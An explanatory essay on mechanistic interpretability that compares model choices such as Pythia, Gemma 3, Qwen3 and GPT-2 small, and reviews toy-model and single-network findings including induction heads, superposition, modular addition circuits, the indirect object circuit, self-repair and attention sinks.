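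Suppose a researcher wants to know how the greater-than circuit forms during training. Hanna and colleagues found this circuit in GPT-2 small, but that model has no public training checkpoints, so nobody can trace how the circuit formed there. Pythia has checkpoints, which makes it the natural choice. The researcher would first check that one of the smaller Pythia models can do the task, then find the circuit in the finished network and repeat the patching tests on earlier checkpoints. EleutherAI spaced the first checkpoints closely, which helps if the circuit appears early. Running the same tests on models trained with other seeds would show whether the timing is typical.

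The plan fails if only models above 410 million parameters can do the task, because Pythia has a single seed at those sizes. The researcher could still describe how the circuit formed in one run, or use OLMo for a larger and more modern network, but could not tell how much the timing varies by chance. Trott points out that not every study needs this much. A researcher who only wants to know whether a circuit sits at a similar depth in different networks doesn't need checkpoints, and so has many more models to choose from.

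Suppose instead that a researcher wants to know how a chat model refuses a harmful request. GPT-2 small and Pythia are unsuitable because neither had the training that produces refusals. Gemma 3 is a good place to start because the researcher can compare the versions before and after assistant training part by part, and can use the released autoencoders to look for features that respond to harmful requests. Repeating the work on Qwen3 would show whether the mechanism is specific to Google's training, and whether it also operates when the model reasons at length before answering.

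A researcher couldn't use either company's release to find out which training examples taught the model to refuse. They would need OLMo for that, even if it has fewer ready-made tools.

### What researchers use and recommend

In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, Neel Nanda (2025), who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, recommends Qwen3 to newcomers as the default model family as of September 2025. It comes in a good range of sizes, and each model can run with or without explicit reasoning. Most of the models are dense, meaning every parameter takes part in every calculation. Nanda calls Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 decent non-reasoning models, and says he has heard bad things about Llama 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

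Nanda still suggests that beginners use GPT-2 small to learn patching and other core techniques. For research, he wants more attention to reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. He thinks existing methods need a major rethink to deal with these models. Earlier in 2025, in *MATS Applications + Research Directions I'm Currently Excited About*, he had pointed to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of the reasoning model R1 as small enough to study.

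Tool builders still rely heavily on GPT-2 and use it for the first tests of new methods. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, gathered thirteen methods for finding circuits into one library. They have tested six of their implementations on GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, but have validated the other seven only on GPT-2 and only on one task, indirect object identification. In this task, the model must continue "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This is only one library, so it does not show how often interpretability papers in general use GPT-2.

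### How tools and earlier results preserve an old choice

Stock centres, databases and funding help keep biologists with their standard species. *A Pragmatist-Artifactualist view of experimental model organisms* points out that researchers also have a career incentive to stay with organisms that suit their experience and have brought them success.

Such pressures can concentrate attention without anyone agreeing on a standard. *Developmental biologists' choice of subjects approximates to a power law* found no evidence of a distinct group of model organisms. A few species get a great deal of attention, and attention declines steadily across the rest. This pattern would be expected if each new user makes a species more attractive to the next, although other processes can also produce it.

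Software was the first barrier to studying neural networks. In 2022 the Conjecture team complained that the standard tools helped people run models efficiently but did not expose their internals. Nanda was then developing the EasyTransformer library, which became TransformerLens. By Seth and colleagues' count, it now supports more than two hundred architectures, so researchers can read the activations of many newer models as easily as those of GPT-2 small.

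Code that changes a model's weights is less portable, because each model family names and arranges its weights differently. Seth and colleagues have to describe each family separately before their library can prune or edit its models. They have full descriptions for Llama, Qwen and Gemma, less-tested ones for four other families, including GPT-2, and none for Pythia.

The available test prompts also make it harder for researchers to move away from GPT-2 small. Most of the methods in the library need pairs of prompts that differ in just the right way, like the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum pair. Researchers can get these pairs ready-made for the standard tasks, which suit GPT-2 small, but must construct them for anything new. Seth and colleagues blame this for keeping circuit discovery largely confined to the standard tasks.

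Sparse autoencoders tie researchers more strongly to a particular model, because a new set generally has to be trained for each network. The first Gemma Scope covered Gemma 2, so researchers who moved to Gemma 3 could not simply reuse it. Google DeepMind later trained a second set for Gemma 3, which few academic groups could afford to do. Having autoencoders available can also influence which questions researchers ask. Nanda criticises a series of papers, including some of his own, that made small improvements to autoencoders or applied them to one more task without a good reason.

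The existing results on a well-studied network may be its hardest advantage to replace. Someone who invents a method for finding circuits can run it on GPT-2 small and check whether it recovers a circuit that others have described, whereas a new network has no earlier results to compare with. However, the known circuit was itself found with earlier methods, so a better method might disagree with it and look worse.

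GPT-2 small can still be a reasonable choice. *Evaluating the Validity of Model Organisms* asks biologists to state practical reasons such as cost and community support openly, and then to judge whether the organism suits the question. Interpretability researchers could likewise say that they used GPT-2 small because others have already mapped the circuit in it. That is a good reason to test a method there, but it gives no reason to expect the result to hold in Qwen3.

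### Whether to standardise

Researchers who favour a standard network expect it to help them build on each other's work. The Conjecture team thought that studying a few networks deeply would produce more general insights and more powerful tools than studying many shallowly.

To compare results, researchers need a common way of measuring as well as a common network. They often judge a circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour survives. Seth and colleagues point out that the ranking of circuit discovery methods can reverse when the kind of ablation changes, for example from setting activations to zero to replacing them with their average. Research groups have built different choices into their code, so scores from two papers on GPT-2 small may not be comparable.

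The main objection is Sharkey and colleagues' own warning about methods that fail in realistic settings. If researchers require every new method to work on GPT-2 small, they may discard one that works only on large models and spend years refining one that works only on small ones. Redwood Research uses the term "streetlight interpretability" for work on models or behaviours that seem easier to interpret, after the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there.

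Nanda's team has moved towards realistic settings. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how the team gave up trying to reverse-engineer models completely and instead uses current models to work on measurable tasks that stand in for important safety problems. This guards against methods that work only on toy models. But current models soon go out of date. Qwen 3.5 appeared less than six months after Nanda recommended Qwen3, and a field that always moves to the newest release will know few networks in depth.

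The objection applies most strongly to relying on one small network for everything, and much less to using that network for a first test and then requiring a second test on another network. In their library, Seth and colleagues label the six methods they have tested on four model families "stable" and the seven they have tested only on GPT-2 "research", so users can see which results have support beyond one network.

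Testing on more of the available models would help, but those models are not a fair sample of the networks people could build. Trott notes that most of them exist because of particular research or commercial interests. He would like more open models trained under controlled conditions, which he thinks will probably require institutions in several sectors to coordinate on a large scale.

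## Experiments on toy networks built for study

Trott's wish for models trained under controlled conditions is easy to meet when the models are very small. A researcher with an ordinary computer can choose a network's task, data and architecture, train it from as many seeds as needed and inspect every weight. Interpretability researchers call these networks toy models.

A researcher who sets a toy network's task usually knows the right answer, which makes a proposed explanation easier to judge. Researchers also have some hope of explaining everything the network does. By comparison, Hanna and colleagues' greater-than circuit covers one small ability of the many that GPT-2 small has.

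Toy language models have only a few layers but learn from ordinary text, as large models do, whereas most toy models learn a single artificial task. Nanda made the case for them in 2022, when he released twelve with one to four layers. He argued that they could help researchers reach their ultimate goal of understanding large models, because circuits found in small models may recur in large ones and be easier to recognise there. He also expected the work to teach researchers which concepts and tools are useful, though he was less sure of this, because some techniques that work well on toy models seem to work less well on other models. He guessed that enough would carry over to justify a good deal of work on toy models, provided researchers also tested how much did.

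The objection to toy networks is that researchers make them simple by leaving something out, and the missing part may be what matters in a large network. How serious this is depends on what they left out, so each experiment has to be judged separately.

### Induction heads in a two-layer transformer

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied transformers with at most two layers, which had attention heads but no neurons. They left out neurons mainly because they had made much less progress in understanding them, and they call the omission a major weakness of the work.

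"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" begins with a transformer that has no layers. It has access only to the current token (a word or piece of a word), so it can only learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". With one layer, each attention head can also bring forward information from an earlier token, so the network can learn patterns such as "keep … in mind", where "keep" may be some distance back.

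Elhage and colleagues also read the weights of the one-layer network and often found a systematic error. Where a head attends depends on both the current token and the earlier one, but what it copies depends only on the earlier one. If a single head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

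Two layers allow a more powerful method. Suppose a text contains the tokens A B and, some way further on, A again. An induction head predicts that B will follow. To decide where to attend, a head computes a vector called a query at the current position and a vector called a key at each position it could attend to. It attends most to the position whose key best matches the query. The prediction then takes four steps:

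1. At the position of B, a head in the first layer attends to the token just before. It adds to the residual stream a record that this token was A.
2. At the second A, an induction head in the second layer computes a query from the current token, A.
3. The induction head computes its keys from the records that the first-layer head left. The key at B therefore represents "the token before this one was A", which matches the query.
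4. The induction head attends to B and copies its identity forward to the second A, which makes B more likely as the next token.

This takes two layers because step 3 uses the record from step 1, and all the heads in a layer read the residual stream before any of them adds to it. If both heads were in the same layer, the key at B would contain only B, and the query would match the earlier A instead of the token that followed it.

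To test this account, Elhage and colleagues gave the network a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right places, even though knowing which words usually go together doesn't help on such a sequence. The researchers also checked the weights. If the account is right, the matrix that matches queries to keys should pair each token with itself, and the copying matrix should make each token raise its own probability. All the induction heads scored near the maximum on a rough measure of both properties.

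Elhage and colleagues later found a bug in the code behind one of their diagrams. The corrected diagram shows more interaction between heads than they had reported. Two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens, not just the previous token. The four steps still describe the basic mechanism, but the first account was too simple even for a network with two layers and no neurons.

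Elhage and colleagues report that large models also form many induction heads from the same building block, though this does not establish how much those heads contribute in large models. The toy networks' lack of neurons is a bigger limitation. Neurons hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer, and many attention heads interact with them, so an account of attention alone covers less than the remaining third.

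### Superposition in a toy and in real language models

Neurons are hard to interpret partly because many respond to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them with overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out to demonstrate that superposition can occur, which they believed nobody had yet done unambiguously.

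Their network has the same design as the fifteen-parameter example from Bereska and Gavves. It compresses features $x$ to $Wx$ and rebuilds them as $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$. The researchers generated the features artificially, setting each one to zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise to a random value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the squared error between $x'$ and $x$, with more weight on the features the researchers designate as important.

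The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can keep one feature and drop the other, or it can store both by setting $W = [1, -1]$, so that the single stored number is $x_1 - x_2$. With $b = 0$, the second option gives these results:

| Input | Stored number | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) |
| (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | (0, 0.5) |
| (0.8, 0.5) | 0.3 | (0.3, 0) |

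The network recovers either feature perfectly when it occurs alone, but fails when both occur. ReLU is essential to this recovery because without it, the network would output (0.8, −0.8) for the first input.

Sparsity determines whether storing both features or dropping one is better. If each feature is absent 90% of the time, the two occur together in only 1% of inputs. For two equally important features, the average squared error is then about 0.003 with both stored and about 0.031 with one dropped. If both features are always present, storing both gives an error of about 0.33, against 0.08 for dropping one. The two options give equal error when each feature is present about 57% of the time.

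Elhage and colleagues trained a network with five features and two dimensions, and found that it stores more features as they become sparser. When the features are always present, the network stores only the two most important, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity it stores four features as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stores all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

Elhage and colleagues were cautious about applying their results to real networks because they suspected that the regular shapes were at least partly peculiar to their toy network. The experiment also starts from a list of separate features that the researchers wrote themselves, whereas nobody has such a list for a language model.

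Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, drew a numerical prediction from the toy network and tested it on real language models. They varied how often each feature occurs and changed the training rule to increase or reduce superposition. With little superposition, the network represents only the most frequent features. Its error comes from the features it leaves out, so the benefit of extra dimensions depends on how common those features are.

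With strong superposition, the network represents every feature and the error comes from the overlaps. When many directions share $m$ dimensions, the squared overlap between two of them is typically about $1/m$, so doubling $m$ should halve the error. More generally, if error falls as $1/m^{\alpha_m}$ and the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $1/i^{\alpha}$, Liu and colleagues found that the toy roughly follows

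$$\alpha_m \approx \max\{1,\ 2(\alpha - 1)\}$$

For tokens in ordinary text, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the prediction for language models is $\alpha_m = 1$.

The researchers tested this on four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with sizes from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the network's last matrix, which turns the residual stream into predictions. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as $1/m$, where $m$ is the model's width. They then isolated the part of the prediction error that depends on model size and found that it fell as a power of width, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. They inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results on DeepMind's Chinchilla models. At 0.91, doubling the width leaves 53% of the size-dependent error,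 compared with 50% in the toy model.

The overlap result is weaker evidence than it may appear, because random directions in $m$ dimensions also have an average squared overlap of $1/m$. The exponent is a harder test, but it also depends on things other than superposition. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some error must come from processing in the layers, and that wider models in these families also tend to be deeper. To explain an exponent near 1, they have to assume that the two sources of error shrink at similar rates. They expect depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters, where developers have mostly added layers.

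The test also covers only tokens at the output, not the more abstract features in the middle layers that interpretability researchers most want to find. It supports the claim that superposition helps explain why larger models predict better, but it does not show that their internal features are arranged as they are in the toy model.

### Modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small transformers to do modular addition. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes their main network, which had one layer and added numbers modulo 113. They concluded that the network turns each number into an angle and adds by rotation. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) calls this the trigonometric algorithm.

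For example, if the task is to add 7 and 8 on a clock with hours from 0 to 11, the right answer is 3.

1. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle. Each hour is 30°, so 7 becomes 210°, or (−0.87, −0.50), and 8 becomes 240°, or (−0.50, −0.87).

2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these values together to obtain the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

$$\cos(\theta_7+\theta_8) = \cos\theta_7\cos\theta_8 - \sin\theta_7\sin\theta_8 = 0.43 - 0.43 = 0$$

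$$\sin(\theta_7+\theta_8) = \sin\theta_7\cos\theta_8 + \cos\theta_7\sin\theta_8 = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1$$

3. The output layer scores each possible answer $c$ by $\cos(\theta_7+\theta_8-\theta_c)$. A cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 correspond to 90°, the position of 3, so 3 gets the highest score, 1.

The neighbouring answers, 2 and 4, score 0.87, a small margin below the correct answer. With 113 numbers, the closest wrong answer would score more than 0.998. The network therefore uses several clocks that turn at different speeds. On a second clock, where each hour is 150°, the angles for 7 and 8 again add up to the position of 3, but 2 and 4 are far from that position and score −0.87. When the network adds the scores from both clocks, the answer 3 scores 2 and no other answer scores more than 1. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025),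 the transformers in the original study used between three and eight of these speeds, or frequencies.

Nanda and colleagues checked the algorithm by examining the network's weights and activations, and by ablating particular frequencies to see how this affected its performance. They then used the algorithm to explain grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, and seemingly suddenly, becomes good at new ones. Because they knew which algorithm to look for, they could measure how much of it was present at each stage of training. The algorithm developed gradually while the network still did badly on new examples, and the sudden improvement came when training removed the memorised answers.

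*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in a network with a quite different design, an image generator that does modular addition with pictures. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* also cites evidence that changing the training settings can lead to a qualitatively different mechanism.

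### Addition in language models

Language models usually add ordinary numbers, which do not wrap round, but the last digit of a sum does. For example, 6 + 9 ends in 5, as it would on a clock with ten hours. A language model could therefore use a clock to find the last digit, but would need another method to find the size of the answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark report a similar result in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). The language models they studied represent numbers along a helix, which combines circles of several periods with a straight line that tracks size. They argue that the models add using a version of the clock algorithm.

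In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues instead describe a "bag of heuristics", a collection of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range. Each neuron raises the probability of the answers that fit its pattern, and the right answer gets the most support overall.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the size of the sum. Another computes its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and combining the two gives 95.

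Much of the apparent conflict comes from describing networks at different levels. A neuron that responds whenever the answer ends in 5 is a heuristic in Nikankin and colleagues' terms. Its response also repeats with a period of ten, so a network can easily build it from the circles that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe. Claude's two pathways fit either description, since one handles a repeating pattern and the other handles size.

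Researchers still disagree about whether a single procedure ties these parts together. If the model mainly uses the clock algorithm, ablating the circles should damage addition in a regular way across all pairs of numbers. If it relies on a bag of heuristics, ablating a few neurons should damage only the sums that fit their patterns. Both explanations could be partly true, and different models may combine the two methods in different proportions.

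The toy network was a better guide to how language models represent numbers than to the whole procedure they use for addition, much as *E. coli* was only a partial guide to gene regulation in eukaryotes. One likely reason is that the toy's training covered only addition modulo one number and rewarded exact answers on every pair. A language model learns addition alongside many other tasks, so rough methods that often help are worth keeping.

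### How far complete explanation has got

Nanda and colleagues say they fully reverse-engineered their addition networks. Elhage and colleagues are more guarded about the one-layer transformer. They can rewrite each of its heads as tables of how tokens affect one another, which leaves no mystery about the algorithm, but a single table has about 2.5 billion entries. They compare this to understanding a large database, where a person knows what a query does but cannot keep the contents in mind.

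The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, uses a stricter standard. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest network ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

ARC requires an explanation to yield an estimate of the network's accuracy, which the researcher must derive from the weights rather than by running the network on examples and counting its mistakes. ARC then measures the remaining surprise in bits, adding one for each fact about the weights that the researcher had to check and could not have predicted. A full explanation should leave no more surprise than the selection that training applied to the network.

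ARC's most-studied networks find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The simplest has ten parameters and receives two numbers, so it only has to pick the smaller. ARC showed that its output divides the possible inputs into six regions, with a simple linear formula in each. In four of them the formula always gives the right answer. In the other two, the formula compares the numbers after giving them weights that are equal to within about one part in 2,000, so it fails only when the numbers are almost identical. The predicted error rate is about 1 in 13,000, which closely matches the measured rate. ARC counts about 40 bits of surprise in this argument, and thinks training plausibly applied as many bits of optimization.

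Checking region by region soon becomes impractical because the number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length. For the 32-parameter network, which receives three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time, ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to shorten the work. The next network it studied closely has 432 parameters, receives ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of its sixteen neurons do. One of these tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. The other eleven are mostly too densely connected to separate in this way.

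ARC used the idea behind those five neurons to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in its design, and it could not derive the 95.3% from the weights. Others found more structure. One showed that four of the neurons closely follow a simple formula based on the largest number so far, the second largest and how long ago the largest appeared, but called this far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards.

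ARC's test is much harder than the one most interpretability researchers apply. Nanda and colleagues worked out what the modular addition network does and confirmed this by ablation, even though it has far more than 432 parameters. ARC's results show how much an explanation can leave out when it is judged by whether the main parts make sense, though they do not undermine Nanda and colleagues' finding. ARC also points out that large language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so anyone who hopes to explain such a model completely should be able to explain the AlgZoo networks first.

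OpenAI researchers have tried to train networks that are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues trained language models in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they then pruned away everything not needed for the task. The remaining circuits often had parts with recognisable meanings and few connections between those parts.

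Sparsity here refers to connections, whereas in the superposition experiments it refers to how often features occur. Sparse connections make a model less capable for its size. Larger sparse models ease the trade-off between capability and readability, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the circuits readable. Like SoLU networks, sparse models may also not be typical of ordinary models. Gao and colleagues have early results from linking the two, which could eventually show whether they compute in similar ways.

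### From a possible mechanism to an actual one

A single toy network is enough to prove that ordinary training can produce a mechanism. This was useful for studying superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A linear network never gains by doing this, and it was not obvious that adding ReLU would change that. Toy networks can also reveal flaws in a method. If a tool for finding circuits misses the rotations in a network known to add by rotation, researchers have little reason to trust it on a network they do not understand. Even if the tool finds them, it needs further testing before researchers can rely on it for other networks.

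Failure to find a mechanism in a toy network is only weak evidence that other networks lack it. Someone who studied only one-layer transformers would never see an induction head, and might conclude that language models continue repeated text by some cruder form of copying.

A toy network also can't show that a larger network uses the same mechanism, even for the same task, because several methods may work in the larger network and it may benefit from combining them. Researchers have to look inside the larger network to find out. Knowing the toy's mechanism makes that search easier, as knowing about the rotations did for addition, but it also makes it tempting to stop searching once they have found that mechanism.

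## Close studies of a single network, and the quirks they mistook for rules

InceptionV1 learned from photographs and GPT-2 small from web text, so a mechanism found in either is one that a working network uses. Later work on other networks has shown that researchers sometimes mistook a quirk of one of these two for a general rule, and at least once suspected that a general pattern was peculiar to the network they were studying.

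### Curve detectors and dog heads in InceptionV1

Researchers already knew InceptionV1 well when Olah and colleagues began tracing its circuits. Google engineers had used it in 2015 for DeepDream, which altered photographs to exaggerate whatever the network's neurons responded to. Researchers therefore had pictures of its neurons and experience in reading them. Olah and colleagues seem to have chosen the network because of this earlier work, since nobody had shown that it was typical of image networks.

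The best-studied example is the curve detectors, a family of neurons in an early layer. They respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and together they cover every orientation.

Olah and colleagues supported this description with seven kinds of evidence. Images generated to make a neuron respond as strongly as possible showed curves. The photographs that excited it most also contained curves at the expected angle. The neuron responded to artificial curves but only weakly to straight lines and sharp corners. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron's response faded as the response of the next neuron in the family grew.

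The other three kinds of evidence came from the network's weights. A curve detector takes most of its input from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. Its positive weights are arranged in a curve, so at each point along that curve, short pieces of edge running in the right direction excite the neuron and pieces running the opposite way inhibit it. Neurons in later layers use the curve detectors to recognise circles and spirals. Finally, the researchers set all the weights by hand according to this account, and these neurons behaved much like the originals.

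Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision network they examined carefully. Besides the four networks illustrated in their essay, they mention InceptionV3, some plain networks trained from scratch, and networks trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. The Places365 networks are especially useful evidence because they learned from different photographs with different labels. However, in the essay they do not repeat all seven tests on these networks or show that the same pattern of weights builds the detectors in each, so the evidence that the feature recurs is stronger than the evidence that its circuit does.

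InceptionV1 also has many neurons for parts of dogs because it was trained on ImageNet, whose thousand categories include about a hundred dog breeds that the network had to learn to tell apart. Olah and colleagues traced one dog circuit through four layers. One pathway detects heads facing left, and a mirror-image pathway detects heads facing right. Each inhibits the other, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way.

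A network trained to recognise kitchens and beaches would be unlikely to learn this circuit. It might still use the same general design, handling two cases separately and then combining them. Olah and colleagues call such recurring designs motifs and suspect they may eventually matter more than individual circuits.

InceptionV1's dog neurons also affect how it represents cars. One layer has a car detector, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. A network with few dog neurons would have to represent cars with other neurons, although it could still use superposition.

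### How GPT-2 small finds the indirect object

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They generated test sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Their main measure was the gap between the two names' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, which averaged 3.56.

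They worked backwards from the model's output. They replaced each attention head's output with the value it had on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along the direct route to the model's output. If the gap shrank, the head was helping to choose the name. They then looked for earlier heads that influenced those heads, and so on. The resulting circuit contains 26 heads in seven groups.

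| Group | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is repeated |
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", use that copied information to find where the first "John" was |
| S-inhibition heads | At the end of the sentence, collect these signals and steer the name mover heads away from "John" |
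| Name mover heads | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps to limit the cost of confident mistakes |
| Backup name mover heads | Take over the copying if the name mover heads are missing |

Together the heads carry out a simple procedure: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other.

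If this account is right, repeating Mary's name should confuse the model. Wang and colleagues inserted "Mary had a good day" between the two parts of the sentence, and the model preferred "John" 23% of the time. When the extra sentence repeated John's name, the model preferred "John" only 0.4% of the time. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

When Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside the circuit, the circuit kept 87% of the gap between the names. In a harder test, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and checked whether performance fell equally in both. The results matched for heads chosen at random and for whole groups. But the account is incomplete even for GPT-2 small, because a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, nearly the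 size of the original gap.

Wang and colleagues did not firmly claim that other models contain this circuit. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, they found a few heads that acted directly on the output, as in GPT-2 small, but some of these did not attend to the two names. They still compared their work to the study of model organisms, and expected close study of one task in one model to reveal phenomena "likely to be found in broader circumstances".

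Three separate things might carry over from GPT-2 small to another model. The *phenomenon* is what an observer can measure, here that the model chooses Mary. The *algorithm* is the steps that produce it, here discarding the repeated name. The *parts* are the heads and neurons that carry out the steps. Another model might choose Mary with a different algorithm, such as working out who is giving and who is receiving. Or it might run the same algorithm with different parts, using neurons to discard the repeated name where GPT-2 small uses heads.

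A familiar component can also be part of a different algorithm in another network, so finding one does not establish what it does there. In Elhage and colleagues' two-layer transformers, an induction head copies the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. In GPT-2 small's circuit, the induction heads mainly pass on the position of the first "John".

The task is still in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to study why GPT-2 small gets some prompts wrong, partly so that the results could be compared with the known circuit.

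### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. To check that they had not missed any name mover heads, they ablated all the known ones at once. They expected the circuit to fail, but the gap between the two names' logits fell by only 5% because other heads had begun to copy the name. They picked out the eight heads with the most influence after the ablation. Four of these normally behave much like name mover heads, and the other four do something different.

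They suspected dropout, a training method that sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each step. A network trained this way can't rely on any one part always working, so it might learn backups. OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout, but many later developers don't use it. If dropout was the cause, backup heads would be a quirk of GPT-2 and other networks trained with it.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar repair in a model trained without dropout. They gave 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, to a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They ablated one whole layer of attention heads at a time and measured how much every other layer then added to the score of the model's preferred answer.

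When researchers removed an important attention layer, a later one often contributed more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. Neurons in late layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less after the removal. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in that score.

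McGrath and colleagues conclude that they have disproved the dropout explanation, and suggest that self-repair may be an example of universality. Their result shows that a network can develop self-repair without dropout, but dropout may still have made the backup heads in GPT-2 stronger or more numerous.

The two experiments also differ in task, model size and what the researchers removed. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, avoided many of these differences by ablating individual heads across several model families and sizes on ordinary text. They compared how much a head directly adds to the score of the correct next word with how much that score falls when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3.

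Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the model overcorrected and did better without the head.

Perhaps 30% of the repair came from LayerNorm, a standard component that rescales the residual stream before it reaches other components. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing the head makes the stream smaller. LayerNorm then divides by a smaller number, so even if no spare component takes over, it amplifies everything that remains, including other evidence for the same word.

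Self-repair is therefore a general phenomenon with several mechanisms. GPT-2 small has heads that take over copying, the Chinchilla model also has neurons that stop suppressing the answer, and rescaling accounts for some of the repair in other models. Researchers who use ablation need to allow for all of these mechanisms, because a head may matter a great deal even if the model does almost as well without it.

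### Attention sinks in GPT-2

At each position in a text, an attention head spreads weights that sum to 1 over the current position and the earlier ones. Many heads give a large share of the weight to the first position, whatever word is there. Researchers call this an attention sink and have found it in many families of models. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) worked out how GPT-2 small produces it.

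A head decides how much position $i$ attends to position $j$ by multiplying a query from $i$ with a key from $j$. In GPT-2 these are

$$q_i = x_i W_q + b_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W_k + b_K$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the contents of the residual stream at the two positions. The matrix $W_k$ is the key projection, and $b_Q$ is the query bias, a learned vector that is the same for every input. Multiplying out $q_i \cdot k_j$ gives four terms, one of which is

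$$b_Q \cdot (x_j W_k)$$

This term depends on the position being attended to but not on the position doing the attending. If it is large for the first position, every later position will tend to attend there.

In GPT-2, three components combine to make it large:

1. GPT-2 marks each position by adding a learned vector, the position code, to the word's own vector. The neurons in the first layer transform the first position's code into a vector with three enormous entries, each more than 15 standard deviations from the average.
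2. The key projection has weights that pick up those three entries and turn them into a distinctive key.
3. The query bias points in nearly the same direction as that key, so their product is large.

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this account on 300 texts, each cut to 40 tokens and split equally among ordinary language, maths problems and computer code. They interfered with one component at a time and measured the attention from the second half of each text to the first position, averaged over all heads in layers 4 to 11.

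| Change to the network | Average attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 |
| Replace the first position's code with the second's | 0.017 |
| Swap the transformed codes of the first two positions | 0.035 |
| Make the same swap with the untransformed codes | 0.557 |
| Remove the first word's own vector | 0.561 |
| Skip the neurons in every layer | 0.283 |
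| Remove all position codes | 0.099 |
| Remove the key weights for the three large entries | 0.367 |
| Remove the key weights for three random entries | 0.563 |

Replacing the first position's code removes the sink completely, judged against the attention of about 0.034 that the position would get if heads spread their attention evenly. Removing the first word has almost no effect, so the sink depends on the position, not the word. The two swaps show that the later layers respond to the code only after the first layer has transformed it. The sink keeps 45% of its strength without the query bias, and Ran-Milo and colleagues accept that something else in GPT-2 must also contribute.

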